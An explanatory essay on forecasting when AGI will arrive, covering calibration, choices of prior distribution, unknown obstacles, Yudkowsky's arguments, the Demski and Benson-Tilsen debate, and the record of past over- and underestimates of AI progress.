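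Whether AGI is possible, how to build it, and when it will arrive are separate questions, and confidence about one doesn't justify confidence about another. Someone who argues that AGI will come soon because it must be possible hasn't explained how it would be built. It is also a mistake to argue that AGI must be decades away because nobody knows how to build it, since not knowing how leaves the date uncertain.

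### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if things happen as often as her probabilities imply. About seven in ten of the events she gives a 70% chance should happen, and about nine in ten of her 90% ranges should contain the right answer.

Most people's forecast ranges are too narrow. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, describes asking his readers for a range they were 90% sure contained the percentage of human contestants that the best AI system would beat in a programming competition. Their ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half can turn out to be right, even though anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving 0% to 100%.

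A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but she can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Ignorance justifies widening a forecast only to the extent that the available evidence leaves the outcome uncertain.

A wide forecast can still guide decisions. Suppose a company gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within five years and spreads the rest over the following century. If preparing now costs $1 million and would save $50 million if AGI arrives within those five years, the expected saving is $5 million. The company should prepare, even though AGI probably won't arrive that soon.

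Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* uses the mathematicians' term "aleatoric uncertainty" for uncertainty that comes from chance in the world itself, such as the bounce of a ball. Whether today's methods are enough for AGI is more like a coin that has already landed under someone's hand. A forecaster who puts the chance that they are enough at 50% is describing her own knowledge, and one good piece of evidence could move her close to 0% or 100%. A large revision, such as Hassabis taking four years off his forecast during 2026, is therefore not in itself a sign of carelessness.

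### Spreading probability both ways

The simplest response to ignorance is to assign more probability to both early and late dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to take 5 years or 20, an average of 12.5. If she becomes less sure and changes the two possibilities to 2.5 years and 40, her average rises to about 21 years, but her chance of AGI within three years also rises, from zero to 50%. Because a wait can't be shorter than zero but has no upper limit, ignorance can both raise the average and make an early arrival more likely.

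People who want to be neutral often suggest spreading the probability evenly, but the forecast then depends on what they spread it over. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the wait is between 1 and 100 years. If she spreads her probability evenly over the years, the first ten years get 9%. If she spreads it evenly over orders of magnitude, a wait of 1 to 10 years is as likely as one of 10 to 100, so the first ten years get 50%. If she spreads it evenly over the total amount of research, and research doubles every ten years, the first ten years get very little because nearly all of the century's research happens near the end.

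| What she spreads the probability evenly over | AGI within ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 9% | about 50 years |
| Orders of magnitude | 50% | 10 years |
| Total research, doubling every ten years | 0.1% | about 90 years |

The forecast also depends on the limits of the range. If the forecaster who uses orders of magnitude lowers the shortest possible wait from a year to five weeks, her chance of AGI within ten years rises from 50% to 67%. If she instead raises the longest possible wait to 1,000 years, the chance falls to 33%.

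The two rules also lead to forecasts that change differently over time. After ten years without AGI, the forecaster who spread her probability over years gives AGI an 11% chance of arriving in the next ten, slightly more than she gave it for the first ten. The forecaster who used orders of magnitude gives it a 30% chance, down from 50%.

*The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter replies that there are many possible decades, so each should get a very small probability. The two writers are using different rules without naming them. The commenter's rule would suit someone who knew nothing about the present decade, but it is a poor fit for people who know that companies are spending tens of billions of dollars a year trying to build superintelligence.

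Spreading uncertainty over orders of magnitude seems more natural when someone can't tell whether a problem will take months, years or decades, and Cotra did this for compute in her biological anchors. But no rule is correct for every kind of ignorance. Someone with a view about how many ideas are missing can use the waiting-time model instead, but she must still choose how to spread her uncertainty about the rate of discovery. A forecaster who says only that she is "very uncertain" hasn't said how she spread her uncertainty, which may affect her answer more than any other choice.

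### Unknown obstacles

Some people think ignorance is a reason to forecast later dates, because projects run into problems nobody listed at the start. The Sydney Opera House was supposed to open in 1963 and opened in 1973, partly because builders started work before the engineers knew how to construct the roof.

This is a good argument against any forecast that adds up the known steps. If a researcher thinks AGI needs better memory, which will take three years, and continual learning, which will take four, then seven years is too short unless her list is complete, because any step she missed would add to the total.

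The possibility of unknown obstacles is a weaker argument against forecasts based on the speed of past progress. AI researchers ran into unexpected obstacles throughout the past decade, so the measured trend already includes those delays. Adding more time for unknown obstacles would count them twice, unless there is a reason to expect the next ones to be worse. Unknown shortcuts could also speed up progress. For example, the designers of AlphaGo Zero found that they could train it without human games.

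### Can anyone say "not soon"?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that ignorance removes the grounds for saying that AGI is far off. Two years before he flew, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he led the first one.

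Yudkowsky thinks "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether a technology is fifty years away or two. An average researcher may feel this way even after someone else has succeeded, because progress depends on the people who know most, and the average researcher may not know what they know. If experts are equally likely to say "I don't see how to do it" whether the technology is near or far, hearing them say it should not change anyone's forecast.

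Yudkowsky also described a conference panel of well-known AI researchers who agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. One named Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The best systems were scoring 50% to 60%, and the researcher was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90%. Within months, one had reached about 70%. Yudkowsky concluded that most confident statements about AGI's distance, in either direction, were not based on any model of how the field would progress.

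A survey of 352 researchers supports him. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 44 years. It asked others a very similar question about every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% only after 121 years. One reader suggested that the second group gave later dates because they had just answered questions about a series of increasingly difficult jobs. Even so, if the forecast can change by 77 years depending on how the question is asked, the researchers can't know much about the date.

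Yudkowsky's historical examples are less convincing, because he chose cases where the technology came soon. Physicists in the 1950s who thought commercial fusion power was decades away were right. Even a big surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, as another reader showed with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up always expects to need 20 more rolls on average, even just before the 1 comes up. This is no mistake if she also gives the next roll a 5% chance. Wright's and Fermi's mistake was being too confident, and we would have to count all of experts' forecasts to show that they usually make it.

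The argument removes one reason for confidence that AGI is far away. It doesn't give a reason to expect AGI soon, and Yudkowsky didn't say that it did. He thought the best forecasters might say "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" whether a development was one day or decades away.

### Predicting the endpoint

We can predict that an ice cube will melt into a puddle, but not which corner will melt first. Yudkowsky thinks AI is similar in that people can sometimes say useful things about what would follow from a big development, but can rarely predict its timing more than a year or two ahead.

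Not knowing how AGI will be built harms a forecast least when many approaches could work. If there are five independent ways to build AGI and each has a 50% chance of eventually working, the chance that at least one works is 97%. A forecaster could be very confident that at least one will work without knowing which.

But the five routes to AGI are not independent, because a long war, a worldwide ban or a collapse in investment could block all of them. The prediction that AGI will eventually exist therefore assumes that people keep trying. It also doesn't include a date, whereas we know roughly how long an ice cube takes to melt.

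### Mistaking ignorance for difficulty

People often mistake their own confusion about something for a property of the thing itself. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of vitalism, the belief that physics and chemistry could never explain life. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist of his time, still defended it in 1903. Living things seemed mysterious because biologists did not yet understand them, and what later changed was the biologists' understanding rather than the living things.

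If mystery is a fact about the observer, then the fact that nobody understands intelligence is not evidence that it can't be understood. Yudkowsky and Soares look for evidence in how intelligence itself behaves. Someone thousands of years ago could have noticed that fire burned in much the same way in many places and guessed that it had one underlying cause. Intelligence shows a similar regularity, since one brain design was enough to make both stone axes and nuclear reactors.

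This is a good argument that intelligence is not a sacred mystery and that people can eventually understand it, but it does little to show when they will. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some scientific mysteries took hundreds of years to solve, and they think humanity is nowhere near a mature science of intelligence. They also allow that a particular system, such as ChatGPT, could stay hard to understand for decades.

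The same mistake can also make a problem look easy. In 1966 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to have students build a large part of a computer vision system over one summer, but computer vision took decades. Because people see without effort, the researchers had little idea how much work the brain does to recognise a cup.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a similar mistake in 2016 when he predicted that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. According to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he now calls this "way early". He had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. Hinton didn't know about the rest of a radiologist's work, so he left it out of his forecast.

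Both sides should therefore be able to give reasons beyond how hard or easy the problem feels. Someone who thinks AGI is very hard should be able to name something that makes it hard, other than that nobody has done it. Someone who thinks AGI is one clever idea away should be able to explain what the idea must achieve and why so little work would remain afterwards.

### Demski and Benson-Tilsen

Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who have both worked on AI theory at MIRI, argued about this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue on the forum LessWrong. Demski began by giving superintelligence a 50% to 60% chance of arriving by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave it about 1% or less, and wanted to know what Demski could see that justified more than a coin flip. His own argument was:

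1. General intelligence probably needs several ideas about algorithms.
2. Computers don't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel is not a bridge, so general intelligence is probably a long way off unless there is evidence otherwise.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of the ideas.
4. People should therefore be fairly uninformed about the date, though leaning somewhat earlier.
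5. An uninformed forecast is smeared out over time, and so is long.

Demski accepted that several ideas were needed, but expected them to be easier to find. He also objected that the second step would imply that bridges are always a long way off, even though piles of steel do become bridges when people are trying to build them. Benson-Tilsen agreed that such efforts make a bridge much more likely, and likely to come sooner. But he thought that anyone who predicts the first bridge within a few years must know roughly what it takes to build one, and ideally have seen the main parts work.

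Benson-Tilsen's argument is a strong reply to a confident short forecast, but its last step is weak because a "smeared out" forecast isn't necessarily a long one. A forecast spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 years is very smeared out, but gives a 50% chance within ten years. An even spread over years would have to cover 500 years to give a 1% chance in the next five, so ignorance alone doesn't justify a figure as low as his.

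He had other reasons too. He thought the missing ideas were of a kind that most researchers never have and that even a genius has only a few times in a lifetime. He also thought language models had improved by absorbing what people had written, and that this source was running out. He compared extrapolating their progress to watching carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that horses would soon pull a skyscraper. People did build far more powerful vehicles, but they needed new inventions.

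Demski's main evidence was that AI companies had already changed their methods when the old ones reached a limit. They added training on human feedback in 2022 and training for reasoning in 2024. Assuming one change every two years, he expected one or two more before AI could greatly speed up research. He thought even an uncreative AI might do this if it could quickly find, combine and test every published idea. A professor's plan that once needed 30 years of students' work might then take a few weeks.

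At an earlier live discussion, an audience member had compared the search for AGI to whack-a-mole. Whenever Demski explained how to fix one weakness, another would appear, so he should expect more that nobody had thought of yet. Demski answered that AI developers can keep playing, because a failed experiment doesn't stop them from trying again. This is a good reason to think they will eventually succeed, but we can't use it to estimate how many weaknesses they will have to fix.

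Near the end, Demski wrote out what had to happen for his forecast to come true. Either one or two more changes in training would have to produce AI capable of major innovations, or larger training runs alone would have to produce it before the money ran out around 2028. He had already given larger runs alone at most a 10% chance of doing so by 2030. After seeing the steps side by side, he lowered his overall figure to about 30%. He did so because he had been giving the conclusion more probability than the steps could support, not because he had learned anything new about AI.

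Some of what they agreed on is now out of date. Demski had complained that models' proofs of new theorems usually contained a basic error, and that newer models only made the errors harder to find. He guessed that the fault came from training and could be fixed, and Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis the next year supports that guess. Benson-Tilsen could answer that his prediction was about something else. He had said that language models would probably not invent many concepts that mathematicians find interesting, or do insightful science on their own, within a few years.

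People could agree on a forecast and still disagree about what to do. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen argues that more people should prepare for AGI arriving in 20 or 50 years. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts much of the case for wide forecasts but thinks most people should concentrate on the early dates, because their work would make more difference if AGI came soon.

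### Early optimism

The best-known early forecasts of AI were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected researchers to largely solve the problem of AI within a generation.

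Simon and Minsky were not typical forecasters. In a survey from the early 1970s, most of the computer scientists who answered did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. This weakens the inference, which people often make, that AI forecasts are always too early. Muehlhauser (2016) examined whether today's forecasters should correct for such a tendency, in a study for Open Philanthropy. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* explains how optimists can dominate the published record. They are more likely to become AI experts, and a forecast of AI within 20 years is more likely to be published than one of AI in a century.

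Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 95 published predictions of when AI would reach human level. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years away. They found no support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. They also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as non-experts', a claim many people have since repeated.

That last result came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Ray Kurzweil and several others therefore appeared in both groups. They accepted the correction, and Armstrong worked out new figures:

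| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |

So the groups did differ, although the data are sparse. The difference doesn't show which group was right. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so the optimism of AGI researchers could come from inside knowledge or from who chooses the job.

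### Recent underestimates

Since about 2021, most forecasters have made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. That year, skilled forecasters expected the best AI to score 57% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, by June 2022, but it scored 68%, according to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. Across four tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

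In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026. Several of the forecasts came from a panel of over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this panel in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

| Group | Todd's verdict | Example |
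|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and the public | Too slow by the most | Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026. They reached $100 billion by July |
| AI experts | Better, but still too slow | In a 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054 |
| AI company leaders | Slightly too optimistic | What they expected in six months took 6 to 18 |
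| Todd himself | Mostly too slow | He expected 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September |

The Riemann hypothesis was one of those problems, so the researchers' forecast was wrong by about 28 years. Todd did no better on this question, giving AI a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

He says he erred partly because he couldn't tell whether the speed-up of 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also failed to see that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

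If other forecasters made the same compromise, their errors are not independent evidence. Twenty people underestimating the same acceleration counts as one surprise, and the next surprise could be a slowdown. Todd also had a reason to look for underestimates, because he had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, though he did report his failures.

Other forecasts from the same decade were fairly accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews 32 milestones from the survey that produced the figures of 44 and 121 years, and judges the experts' predictions "just right" overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, close to the actual result of 40.7%, but the forecast for a test of computer security skills was 20 percentage points too low. People seem to do reasonably well on specific questions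 a few years ahead, even when they can't give a stable date for AGI.

### Is there a fixed correction?

In 1965, Simon forecast that machines would be able to do any human job within 20 years. After 61 years they still can't, so his forecast needs multiplying by at least three. Applying the same correction in 2024 to the researchers' 30-year forecast for a great mathematical problem would have moved the date from 2054 to about 2114. The problem took about two years, so their forecast needed dividing by about 15. Dividing Simon's forecast by 15 would have predicted machines able to do any human job by 1966.

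The forecasters who underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament also overestimated green technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Forecasts about AI split in a similar way. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, notes that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but that the transformation many of them also predicted has not arrived. Hinton's forecast failed partly because, although AI did learn to interpret many scans, cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them. Moving every AI forecast earlier because of Todd's results would have made Hinton's worse.

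Past forecasts give better reason to widen new ones than to shift them in one direction. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, studied five well-known cases and found that experts were generally overconfident. Carlini's readers were overconfident too. A forecaster whose 90% ranges have contained the answer only half the time can widen her next ranges without knowing whether they would otherwise be too high or too low.

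A forecaster should usually start from the current trend when predicting measurable things over a few years. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the trend. Forecasts of AGI can't be checked this way, because no forecast of its arrival has yet come true. The forecaster also can't simply trust whoever did best on the short-term questions, since accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to what people believed about risks over the rest of the century.
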